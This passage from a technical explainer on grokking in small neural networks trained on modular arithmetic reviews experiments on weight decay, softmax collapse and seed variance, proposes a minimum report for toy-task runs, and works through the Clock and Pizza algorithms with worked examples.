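Liu and colleagues tested the prediction in that set-up. The time to generalize was inversely proportional to weight decay over roughly two orders of magnitude, although some seeds consistently took longer than others. Nanda and colleagues also state that weaker decay slows generalization. However, they give 3,000 epochs for the weakest setting (0.3) and 20,000 for the strongest (3), which is the opposite pattern, so they probably swapped the two counts by mistake.

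Some other forms of regularization can replace weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks generalized in all three seeds when trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, at rates of 20 and 50 percent. None generalized with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. The researchers suggest that this penalty concentrates the computation in a few neurons, while adding angles requires many.

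If large starting weights cause the delay, enlarging them should produce it in ordinary tasks. Liu and colleagues did this for images, text and molecules, and also cut the training data sharply:

| Task | Training examples | Starting weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,000 of 60,000 | Enlarged, ninefold in one set of runs | Test accuracy rose long after the network had fitted the training set |
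| Judging film reviews (IMDb) | 1,000 | 6 times the usual size | Overfitting by step 100, generalization from about step 1,000 |
| Predicting a property of molecules (QM9) | 200 | 3 times the usual size | Test loss fell sharply around step 10,000 |

The effect was weaker than on toy tasks, especially for the reviews, where accuracy rose gradually. The delay did not appear with large training sets, or in any of the three tasks with standard starting weights. The molecule runs used no weight decay, so the formula above cannot explain why they generalized. The team infers that training itself pushed the weights towards smaller values in some other way.

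When a transformer's weights started at 0.8 times their usual size and their norm was held constant throughout training, its training and test accuracy on addition modulo 113 rose almost together. In an ordinary run, the norm first grew while the network memorized, then fell below its starting value as the network generalized.

This does not explain why addition shows a delay with standard starting weights when digit recognition does not. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the inputs are represented. A network that treats the numbers as unrelated symbols has to learn on the order of *p*² separate cases for a modulus of *p*. If its embeddings place the numbers in a useful order, it needs to learn only about *p* cases, which smaller weights can handle. Weights that suit the initial, random embeddings are therefore too large for the ordered ones. Images are already in a nearly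 useful form, so a network can classify many of them correctly before it learns a better representation.

### The loss function and numerical precision

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that generalized late on modular addition without weight decay, while their weight norm grew substantially. This is a counterexample to the account based on weight norm, because it shows that grokking does not require the norm to shrink. The paper's explanation starts from the way computers add numbers.

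The softmax gives each answer a probability by raising *e* to the power of its score and dividing by the sum of these terms over all answers. If the right answer's score is 17 higher than a wrong answer's, the wrong answer's term is about 0.00000004 times the right one's. Networks usually store numbers in 32 bits, which hold about seven significant digits, so adding the small term to the large one changes nothing. If this happens for every wrong answer, the computed probability of the right answer is exactly 1 and its loss is exactly 0. The loss then provides no signal for raising the right answer's score further. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

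The scores grow this large because of the loss function. Once a network gets every training pair right, it can lower its loss by multiplying all its scores by the same factor. With two possible answers and scores of 2 and 1, the right answer has a probability of 73 percent. Multiplying both scores by ten raises that to more than 99.99 percent, although the network still chooses the same answer. In many networks, enlarging the weights scales the scores in this way. The team found that after the training pairs were fitted, the adjustments to the output layer pointed largely in this direction.

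Networks with two hidden layers were trained on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. Given enough training data, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped rising when softmax collapse set in. The improvement stopped later when the softmax was computed in 64 bits, and earlier in 16 bits. With 40 percent of the addition table as training data, collapse came before any improvement in test accuracy, and using 64 bits did not help. In a separate run that was already generalizing, removing the learning signal from the right answers at epoch 6,000 stopped the improvement in much the same way.

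Two changes to training support this explanation. In the first, Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows linearly for positive scores and approaches zero slowly for negative ones. With this version, called StableMax, networks generalized late without weight decay. In the second, they removed the part of each weight update that only scales the existing weights up or down. This almost eliminated the delay, and a transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps. Collapse therefore explains why some networks never generalize, and the growth of the scores explains much of the delay in others.

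These results also help explain why Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalized without weight decay or another form of regularization, while Power and colleagues' best-known division run generalized with weight decay switched off. According to Prieto and colleagues, a network can generalize without regularization if it has enough data to make progress before collapse. A task may therefore require weight decay only at a particular numerical precision. Too much weight decay can also prevent full generalization, as it did in one of their networks at a multiplier of 8.

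Squared error measures how far each score is from a target value, so it does not reward scores that keep growing past the target. Networks with one hidden layer can generalize late with this loss and no weight decay, but deeper ones did not in Prieto and colleagues' tests. With the usual loss and no weight decay, changing the scale of the scores affected how soon the networks memorized, but no scale made them generalize. Experimenters therefore have to consider the starting scale, the loss and weight decay together.

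StableMax is more useful as a diagnostic than as a general improvement. Jeffares and van der Schaar counted a more stable softmax among the practical benefits of grokking research. But when Prieto and colleagues used StableMax in the loss of GPT-2 Small, a language model, the correct next token was among its top five guesses 51.9 percent of the time, down from 60.5 percent. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, accuracy fell from 69.3 to 65.9 percent.

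### A general phenomenon or a product of settings

*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between examples. The linear regression needed a carefully chosen setup, with two training points, three irrelevant inputs, and starting weights of 0.0005 on the useful input and 0.9 on each of the others. It stopped grokking when weight decay was removed. The Gaussian processes showed grokking from typical starting values, though their final accuracy on one task stayed below 100 percent.

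Miller and colleagues also lengthened the delay between the rise in training accuracy and the rise in test accuracy by adding between 10 and 40 random digits to each example in six tasks modulo 7. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of digits. Prieto and colleagues removed the delay for addition modulo 113 by encoding each number as a random string of 14 ones and zeros, instead of giving it its own input, which made the examples harder to memorize. Training and test accuracy then rose together without weight decay.

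These experiments suggest that the delay depends on how easily a model can fit its training data by a poor method, and how slowly training moves it to a better one. Many kinds of model can meet these conditions, so grokking can occur widely. But for images and text, the experimenters had to create the conditions by discarding most of the data and enlarging the weights. Because the length of the delay depends on the whole set-up, papers on modular addition should state the settings under which their results hold.

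### Counting successes over many seeds

Runs with identical settings can have different outcomes. All five of Nanda and colleagues' main runs generalized, but only two of Hampton and colleagues' ten runs did, on the same table and with the same share of it used for training. If both set-ups had the same success rate, a difference this large would occur about once in 140 times, so some other setting probably matters. Five successes in five runs are also consistent with an underlying success rate as low as about 57 percent, the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval.

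*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) studies how often training succeeds. It uses a transformer with 11,856 weights, small enough to train hundreds of times. The network had already trained on a little English text but performed at chance on standard language benchmarks. Ootani then trained it on sums modulo 10, such as 7 + 5 = 2, and counted a run as a success if accuracy on the hidden cells of the addition table ever reached 70 percent. Every run started from the same weights, so the seed determined only which cells were hidden and the order of the training examples.

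The success rate for addition rose from 20 percent without weight decay to 90 percent at a weight decay of 0.1, then fell to zero at 1. Too much weight decay prevented learning altogether, in line with the U-shaped test loss in *Omnigrok*. The 27 percent reported at 0.01 cannot come from the ten seeds stated, but it matches 81 successes in a separate set of 300 runs.

Further testing disproved three apparent discoveries from early runs. One was that a network this small could not learn *ab* + *cd* modulo 10. The network failed with all ten seeds when trained on about 8 percent of the 10,000 possible inputs, but succeeded with all ten when trained on 30 percent. Ootani describes all three errors as effects of the seed, but this one appeared with every seed and was found only by changing the settings.

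In the early runs, changing the number of processor threads, which divide a calculation between them, also seemed to move the success rate from 95 to 55 percent. The number of threads changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, but rounding means the order can affect the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

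Ootani compared one thread with four on 300 seeds, keeping everything else the same within each pair of runs. With one thread 74 runs succeeded, and with four 81 did, a difference well within chance. The outcome changed for 49 seeds, of which 21 succeeded only with one thread and 28 only with four. One network's accuracy fell from 80 percent to zero. The difference in rounding therefore affected which runs succeeded but had no detectable effect on how many. Any shift in the overall success rate was probably smaller than seven percentage points.

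Over 100 paired seeds, training led to generalization 86 times on a CPU and 85 times on a GPU. This does not support the claim that GPUs suppress generalization, which came from success rates of 45 percent on a GPU and 95 percent on a CPU. Of the 100 seeds, 19 succeeded on one processor and failed on the other, so the hardware changed individual outcomes without consistently favoring either result. Softmax collapse, by contrast, consistently works against generalization.

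The same network also shows that the share of the table used for training matters. It never succeeded when trained on 160 examples of *ab* + *cd*, or 1.6 percent of the table. Ootani then split the task between two networks, one for multiplication and one for addition, and trained each on 80 examples, or 80 percent of its own 100-cell table. At a weight decay of 0.1, this combination succeeded in all ten runs. A single network still failed every time when it was given the original 160 examples with their intermediate steps written out. Most of the advantage came from memorizing small tables almost completely, so the result is more about using data efficiently than about discovering a rule.

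Ootani's success rates measure whether a network generalized at some point, with or without a long delay. In the example runs, training accuracy was never far ahead of test accuracy. The mirror leak can also help a network pass the 70 percent threshold. The weight decay experiment used 80 percent of the table for training. If the split was random over ordered pairs, a network that memorized its training cells and ignored order would average about 75 percent on the hidden ones. Raising the threshold to 80 percent lowered the best success rate from 90 to 70 percent, so some successes were in the range this shortcut can reach. The comparisons of threads and processors are less affected, because both runs in each pair used the same split.

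Ootani's experiments cover one small architecture and moduli up to 10, and Ootani does not claim that large networks are equally sensitive to rounding. But the experiments do show that a single run near the boundary between success and failure is poor evidence for the effect of any setting.

### A minimum report for a run

A report of a toy-task experiment should contain enough for another researcher to repeat it and to judge how much the result depends on chance:

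- **Task and split.** Give the operation, modulus, input encoding and chance accuracy, and the number of cells in each set. State whether mirror pairs stay together. Use separate seeds for the split and the starting weights, so that each can vary while the other stays fixed.
- **Control.** Run the same code on a table of random answers and report the test accuracy.
- **Training.** Give the architecture, scale of the starting weights, loss function, optimizer, learning rate, weight decay, batch size and number of steps.
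- **Computer.** Record the numerical precision, processor, number of threads and software versions.
- **Outcome.** Choose the success threshold before the runs. Report how many seeds reached it out of all those tried, and when training and test accuracy each crossed it. If the result is the best accuracy during a run, select that moment on cells that are not part of the final test.
- **Comparisons.** Use the same seeds under both conditions and count the runs whose outcome changes. With ten seeds per condition, Ootani treats differences below about 30 percentage points as noise. Before concluding that a network cannot learn a task, vary at least the training share and weight decay.

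## Working out the algorithm the network learned

High accuracy on the hidden cells shows that a network has learned some general method, but not which one. Nanda and colleagues identified the method in their transformer for addition modulo 113 by analyzing its weights and internal activity. They named it Fourier multiplication, but later work, including *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), calls it the Clock algorithm.

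### The Clock algorithm step by step

The algorithm turns each number into an angle, as in the weekday example, and adds the angles using only their cosines and sines. It does this at several frequencies in parallel. At frequency *k*, the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 go around the circle *k* times, so the number *n* has the angle *wn*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. The Fourier feature then has period *p*/*k*.

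At each frequency, the calculation has three steps:

1. The embedding supplies cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*) for the two inputs *a* and *b*.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values in pairs and combine the products according to the addition formulas of trigonometry:
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
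3. The output weights give each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which equals cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*).

Step 2 is the hard one for a network because it multiplies two quantities that both change with the input. In step 3, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants for each answer, so the network can store them as weights.

For 3 + 5 modulo 7 at frequency 1, *w* is 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 has cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and the number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The addition formulas give a cosine of 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62 and a sine of −0.10 + 0.88 = 0.78. These are the coordinates of the number 1. The score of each answer *c* is therefore 0.62 cos(*wc*) + 0.78 sin(*wc*):

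| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | **1** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The right answer wins by 0.38, and the scores fall with distance around the circle.

### Why modulo 113 needs several frequencies

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbors are 3.2 degrees apart. At frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and the answers next to it score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, so the right answer leads by only 0.0015. Another frequency does not help on its own, because 113 is prime and every frequency therefore places the numbers on the same 113 points in a different order. Two wrong answers are always that close to the right one. At frequency 14, they are the answers 8 too high and 8 too low.

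Adding the scores from several frequencies separates the right answer from the wrong ones because different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed most closely uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is 8 off scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. An answer that is 16 off scores 0.994 and 0.96 at those two frequencies, but −0.65 at frequency 52. If all five frequencies had equal strength, the right answer would score 5 in total, and the highest-scoring wrong answer, 16 off, would score 2.59.

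A network could also enlarge a small lead by multiplying all its scores, but this takes large weights, which weight decay shrinks. To put the right answer 10 points ahead, the network would have to multiply a single wave by about 6,500, but the sum of five waves by only about 4. Pearce and colleagues give the same reason why their 24-neuron network, trained on addition modulo 67, uses several frequencies (4, 5, 7 and 26).

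### How Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation

The analysis began with the embedding, a table that holds 128 values for each of the 113 numbers. A Fourier transform rewrites the table as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each. There are 56 distinct frequencies, because going around the circle *k* times in one direction gives the same points as going around 113 − *k* times in the other. Only six frequencies had noticeable strength, and the later layers used five of them. If the strength had been spread evenly over all 56, the Clock explanation would have failed.

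However, a periodic embedding is not conclusive evidence that a network has learned a general algorithm. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network without weight decay that began to generalize, then went back to memorizing even though its embeddings were periodic. To get stronger evidence, Nanda and colleagues examined what the later layers calculate.

The weights that turn the 512 MLP neurons into 113 scores could in principle read over a hundred independent directions. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced these weights with an error of less than 0.55 percent. The team then measured how the neurons' activity along each direction depends on *a* and *b*. For the cosine at frequency 14, the fitted formula was

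44.6 cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − 43.6 sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

which is close to 44 times the cosine of the summed angle. This test could easily have failed. A plus sign would have meant that the network was calculating *a* − *b*, and coefficients of very different size would have meant a mixture of sum and difference. In all ten directions, the predicted wave explained between 93 and 98 percent of the variance.

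The final scores gave a broader test. There are about 1.44 million, one for each possible answer to each pair of inputs, and a sum of five waves, with one fitted strength for each wave, explained 95 percent of their variance. Any network that adds correctly gives its highest score to *c* = *a* + *b*, but there is no reason to expect the remaining scores to follow five waves if the network uses another method.

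The network does the multiplying in two places. An attention head copies information from both numbers and weights each copy by a share of attention. In this network the shares vary as waves in *a* and *b*, so the weighting produces products of cosines and sines. Two of the four heads do this, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two have opposite attention patterns and together mainly amplify all five frequencies.

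Each MLP neuron adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. This acts somewhat like squaring, which produces products because (*x* + *y*)² contains 2*xy*. Pearce and colleagues proved that a network built around a circle can add exactly if its neurons square their inputs, but only approximately with ordinary neurons.

If the network keeps its frequencies separate, each neuron should follow a formula made of cosines, sines and their pairwise products at a single frequency. Such a formula explained more than 85 percent of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons and fit the other 79 less well.

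A good fit could still describe activity that has no effect on the answers. The team therefore used ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network and measuring the effect on its output:

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the MLP activity in the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
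| Remove the activity in those directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

The loss of 5.27 is the strongest result because it is worse than guessing. If the network had a second working method elsewhere, the loss would have stayed low. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also clearly raised the loss, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

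The small improvements in the table are less important than they look. At a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the network already gives the right answer a probability above 99.9999 percent. Removing a path that bypasses the MLP at least triples the loss, but the team ignores that path because the loss remains tiny. By the same standard, a drop from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ shows only that the network does not need the other frequencies.

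Ootani criticizes grokking research for usually reporting single training runs, but Nanda and colleagues repeated their main checks on their four other random seeds. Each network used three or four frequencies, which mostly differed between networks, and removing them raised the loss to at least 6.5. In a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the first write-up of this work, Nanda says the researchers did not fully understand some details of even this small network.

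### Following the algorithm during training

Knowing the final algorithm, the team could return to earlier stages of training and measure how much of it was already there. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually and show a mechanism forming before accuracy jumps:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when the scores keep only their constant part and the waves in *a* + *b* at the five final frequencies. It falls when the Clock algorithm alone begins to give good answers.
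- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed from the scores and everything else stays. It remains low as long as memorized answers are enough, and rises as the network comes to depend on the Clock.

Together with the size of the weights, these measures divide the main run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training and test loss | Progress measures | Sum of squared weights |
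|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high | |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Both stay flat | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss begins to fall | Falls gradually |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Excluded loss levels off, restricted loss keeps falling | Falls sharply |

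For 8,000 epochs, the ordinary loss curves barely changed while the network was replacing memorization with the Clock algorithm. The team attributes the last phase, cleanup, to weight decay, which removes the memorized answers once the network can use the Clock without them. The other four seeds went through the same phases, though the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied.

Test accuracy stays low during circuit formation because the memorized part also affects the scores on hidden cells, where its contribution is wrong. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes this contribution as noise that hampers the general algorithm. Suppose that on one hidden cell the memorized part gives a wrong answer 5 points, while the Clock gives the right answer *g* points. As *g* rises from 0, the network's answer becomes right only once *g* passes 5. If many cells have similar thresholds, accuracy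 jumps even though *g* rises steadily. Cleanup makes the jump steeper by lowering the wrong answer's score while *g* rises.

These measurements count against an earlier explanation of grokking, in which Beren Millidge suggested that training moves randomly among solutions that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalizes. If so, the progress measures should have stayed flat until shortly before the jump. Nanda and colleagues favor the idea that the random starting weights already contain weak fragments of useful circuits, which training strengthens. Each fragment becomes more useful as the others improve, so they strengthen slowly at first and then faster.

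Nanda's favorite evidence for this is a video by Eric Michaud. It shows the initial embedding along the axes where the trained network's circle later appears, and the numbers already form a rough circle. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) develops a similar mathematical explanation, called a lottery ticket mechanism, for two-layer networks without attention.

The sudden rise in accuracy therefore doesn't imply a sudden change inside the network, at least on this task. But both progress measures depend on frequencies that the team chose because they were strong in the finished network, so some growth was certain to appear. The growth is informative because it began thousands of epochs before test accuracy rose. Nanda and colleagues also say they cannot predict when the jump will come, and that their measures apply only to small networks on this task.

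A researcher can avoid choosing the frequencies in advance by calculating the excluded loss for all 56 and taking the highest, but must still know that the network uses waves. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) proposes two measures that also need no list of frequencies. The first is how far a few frequencies dominate the weights, which tracks grokking well on modular addition. The second is how strongly the waves are skewed towards either cosines or sines, which works for multiplication. Someone studying an unfamiliar operation would not know which measure to use. Pearce and colleagues point to methods that forecast grokking from the training loss alone, which might suit networks whose algorithm nobody knows.

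### Why the general method replaces the memorized answers

At epoch 1,400, the network already gets its training pairs right, and the Clock is still too weak to help. A reader of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* asked why training would strengthen the Clock at all, since that requires larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Nanda replied that the memorizing weights probably shrink at the same time, but that he had not investigated this enough to be confident.

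In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) developed this kind of answer into a theory with testable predictions. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. Larger scores for the right answers reduce the training loss, but weight decay penalizes the large weights that help produce them. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one, training can shift a small part of the scores to it and keep the same total scores on the training pairs with smaller weights. Each shift lowers the total loss, so the general circuit can grow long before it can produce the right answers on its own.

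A simplified model shows how far the shift goes. Suppose the general and memorizing circuits have strengths *g* and *m* and give the same scores on the training pairs, so that the training loss depends only on *g* + *m*. Varma and colleagues take the penalty from weight decay to be proportional to

(*g*^(1/κ) *P*g)² + (*m*^(1/κ) *P*m)².

Here *P*g and *P*m are the weight norms that the two circuits need at strength 1, and κ describes how output grows with the weights. In a simple network with κ layers, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^κ. If κ is 2 or more, the loss is lowest when only the more efficient circuit remains. If κ is below 2, both remain, with strengths proportional to *P*^(−2κ/(2 − κ)). For κ = 1.2 and a memorizing circuit that needs twice the norm of the general one, the exponent is −3, so the general circuit is eight times as strong.

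The delay occurs only if the general circuit is slower to learn as well as more efficient. The team simulated this by making each circuit's strength the product of two factors, as in the two-weight network discussed earlier, and starting the general circuit with a much smaller factor. The general circuit didn't grow noticeably until around step 2,500, and test loss fell late. When they made the general circuit less efficient than the memorizing one, test loss never fell. When both circuits could learn equally fast, test loss fell along with training loss. The simulation uses fixed tables of answers in place of learned circuits, so it shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but not that they cause it in a real network.

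#### Predictions about the number of examples

The theory can be tested by varying the size of the training set. A memorizing circuit has to store every new example, so it should need larger weights as the set grows. A general circuit already gives the right answer for new examples and should need no change. The general circuit should therefore become more efficient than the memorizing one once the training set exceeds some critical size. Varma and colleagues tested four predictions with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113.

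They first measured efficiency directly. They trained some networks on random answers, so that these could only memorize. To get networks that used only the general method, they trained others on large parts of the table and kept those in which waves in *a* + *b* − *c* made up more than 95 percent of the size of the scores. To produce equal scores, the memorizing networks needed larger weights as the number of examples rose, while the others needed weights of about the same size throughout. If the general method had also needed larger weights as examples were added, that would have contradicted the theory. The results varied a lot between seeds, perhaps because some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others.

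The next two predictions concern what the team calls ungrokking. They trained a network on the full table until it added perfectly, then continued training it on only a small part of the table. If that part is below the critical size, memorizing it is more efficient than using the general method, so the network should lose the general method. Its accuracy on the removed cells fell from 100 percent to almost zero when the part was small enough, while its accuracy on the remaining cells stayed perfect. Networks often forget old tasks when they train on new examples, but here the researchers only removed examples.

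The theory also implies that the fall should happen abruptly around one training-set size, and that this size should not depend on the strength of weight decay. The fall was abrupt, and the curves for different strengths almost coincided. Most of the other modular operations and rearrangement tasks that the team tried gave similar results.

The fourth prediction was that near the critical size, the network might end with a mixture of both circuits and only middling test accuracy, which the team calls semi-grokking. This prediction was weaker because the theory also allows one circuit to dominate, so finding no mixtures would not have refuted it. The team trained networks with ten random seeds at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six of the 200 runs ended with clearly middling accuracy, and the example the team presents reached 83 percent.

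Some of these mixtures may be temporary. One network trained on 1,532 pairs, 12 percent of the table, reached about 55 percent accuracy after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100 percent. The team suspects that many of the runs that ended with partial accuracy would also have generalized fully with more training. Nanda and colleagues' networks that failed to generalize from 20 percent of the table may just have needed more than 40,000 epochs.

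#### Where the theory is incomplete

Nanda and colleagues' networks for modulus 53 generalized only with stronger weight decay, which is harder to reconcile with Varma and colleagues' theory. Under that theory, the strength of weight decay should affect only how soon the better circuit takes over, not which circuit is better. The result would be consistent with the theory if the runs with weaker decay would have generalized later, which much longer training could test.

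The critical size is also less definite than the theory suggests. A network trained from scratch reached about 70 percent accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, while networks that had first learned the full table kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. The starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds, so efficiency at the end of training doesn't determine the outcome alone. Varma and colleagues call the idea of a single critical size oversimplified.

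The main unexplained case is grokking without weight decay, which Power and colleagues saw on division and Prieto and colleagues saw on addition. Varma and colleagues speculate that gradient descent itself, the procedure that adjusts the weights to lower the loss, has a slight bias toward the general circuit and that weight decay adds to this bias, but their experiments don't test the idea. The experiments also don't explain why general circuits form more slowly, or why the delay grows so steeply as the training set shrinks.

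Their explanation of the sudden transition requires two distinct groups of circuits, one fast and inefficient, the other slow and efficient, with nothing in between. They expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies, so a network could improve without a sudden jump.

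## Repeating the finding on other networks and operations

Nanda and colleagues explained in detail how one small transformer works and ran their main checks on four more of the same design. Networks that have a different design or learn a different operation can resemble these at three levels. They can have the same features, such as circles at the same frequencies. They can use the same algorithm with different features, as the five transformers did. They could also have the same weights, but this practically never happens, because reordering a network's neurons changes its weights without changing its answers.

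*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies in which networks trained on modular addition arranged the numbers in a circle, and calls this a robust regularity. But two networks that arrange the numbers in the same circle can still add them in different ways.

### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59 and varied the attention layer. In a standard transformer, the attention weights depend on the input, which lets the network multiply waves as the Clock algorithm requires. The team also trained a version with constant weights, so that its attention layer could only add the vectors of the two numbers. This version also reached 100 percent accuracy on the hidden cells.

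Adding two points on a circle and halving the result gives their midpoint, which usually lies inside the circle. For the numbers *a* and *b*, the midpoint is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

The second factor depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the center. Modulo 7, these pairs all add up to 1:

| Pair | Angle of the midpoint | Distance from the center | Angle doubled |
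|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 205.7° | 1 | 51.4° |
| 0 + 1 | 25.7° | 0.90 | 51.4° |
| 3 + 5 | 205.7° | 0.62 | 51.4° |
| 2 + 6 | 25.7° | 0.22 | 51.4° |

Doubling the angle brings both ends of the line to 51.4 degrees, the position of the number 1. Zhong and colleagues named this the Pizza algorithm because the lines for different sums cut the disk into slices.

A network can double the angle without multiplying its inputs, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*. Two ordinary neurons produce an absolute value, one passing on the positive part and the other the negative part. Trained networks combine more terms for a closer fit, and one that the team analyzed used 44 neurons for a single circle.

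In the Clock, each answer *c* has the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The Pizza multiplies this by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, the midpoint's distance from the center, so every answer scores zero when *a* and *b* are exactly opposite each other on the circle. On a twelve-hour dial, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums differ. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but modulo 59 the pairs closest to opposite get less than 3 percent of the full score.

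Using several frequencies helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer on another. When the team kept only one circle in the constant-attention network's embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8 percent. With the six strongest directions, it was 91.4 percent. After a circle was isolated, the errors occurred at particular values of *a* − *b*, as the Pizza formula predicts, and that formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the scores, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula.

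### Moving a network from one algorithm to the other

Two measurements distinguish the algorithms without a full analysis of the weights. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in each of the two input vectors. The Pizza algorithm uses only the midpoint of the vectors, so moving either one has the same effect, whereas in the Clock the effect of moving one depends on where the other is. The average similarity of the two responses was 99 percent in the constant-attention network and 33 percent in the standard one.

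Distance irrelevance measures how weakly the right answer's score depends on *a* − *b*. It is the typical spread of that score among pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread over all pairs. A value near zero means that the difference explains almost all the variation, as in the Pizza. The value was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one. When the measurements conflict, Zhong and colleagues use distance irrelevance as the evidence for a Pizza and gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock.

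They then blended the two designs using an attention rate, where 0 means constant attention and 1 means ordinary attention. Networks with circular embeddings mostly learned the Pizza at low rates and the Clock at high rates, with a fairly sharp transition. Wider networks needed a higher rate to switch to the Clock. The team suggests that width strengthens the linear layers more than attention, whose shares remain single numbers at any width. Several training runs at a width of 1,024 produced a Pizza even with ordinary attention. Some networks appear to use the Clock on one circle and the Pizza on another.

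Circles were also less common in these experiments than the list in *Beyond Neural Collapse* might suggest. Only 34 percent of the successful one-layer transformers passed the team's test for circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. The test was strict, so some networks that failed it may have had nearly circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the team did not work out how these networks add. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) also reports the Pizza algorithm, so it is not confined to one team's set-up.

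### Other operations on the same numbers

Subtraction needs only one change to the Clock, a mirrored circle for the second number, so that the angles add to *w*(*a* − *b*). Multiplication needs a different circle, because multiplying numbers means adding their exponents, as in the earlier example modulo 29. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and a network that places the numbers on a circle in this order can multiply by adding angles. It has to treat 0 separately, because 0 is not a power of 3.

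A researcher who looks for waves across the numbers in their ordinary order (0, 1, 2, and so on) could miss this circle. For a prime modulus, the combined strength of the two directions that encode the circle is the same at every nonzero frequency of the ordinary Fourier transform, so the few strong frequencies that identified the Clock would not appear.

Changing the sign of a number moves it by half the list of exponents, so each wave on this circle either stays the same or changes sign. This leaves another trace in the ordinary transform, where each wave consists only of cosines or only of sines. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta and colleagues proposed the skew towards cosines or sines as a progress measure, and this trace would explain why it works for multiplication.

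Some polynomials also reduce to adding angles. For *x*² + *y*², a network can give each number the angle of its square. But no choice of angles on a 97-point circle works for *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, one of the operations that Power and colleagues' networks only memorized. When *x* is 0, the answer is *y*, so all 97 values of *y* need different angles. When *x* is 1, setting *y* to 0 or 96 gives the same answer, so those two values would need the same angle. A network would therefore need more than one sum of angles to compute this operation, though it might still be able to learn it.

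### Group composition with matrices

Adding angles gives the same result in any order, so it cannot handle rearrangements, where order matters. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed a generalization of the Clock that works for any finite group. It uses matrices because the order in which they are multiplied can also change the result.

In mathematics, a representation of a group assigns a matrix to each member so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. The term here does not refer to a network's internal vectors. Irreducible representations, or irreps, cannot be split into smaller ones, and every finite group has a limited number of them. For modular addition, each frequency corresponds to an irrep of two-by-two rotation matrices, whose entries are the cosines and sines of the Clock.

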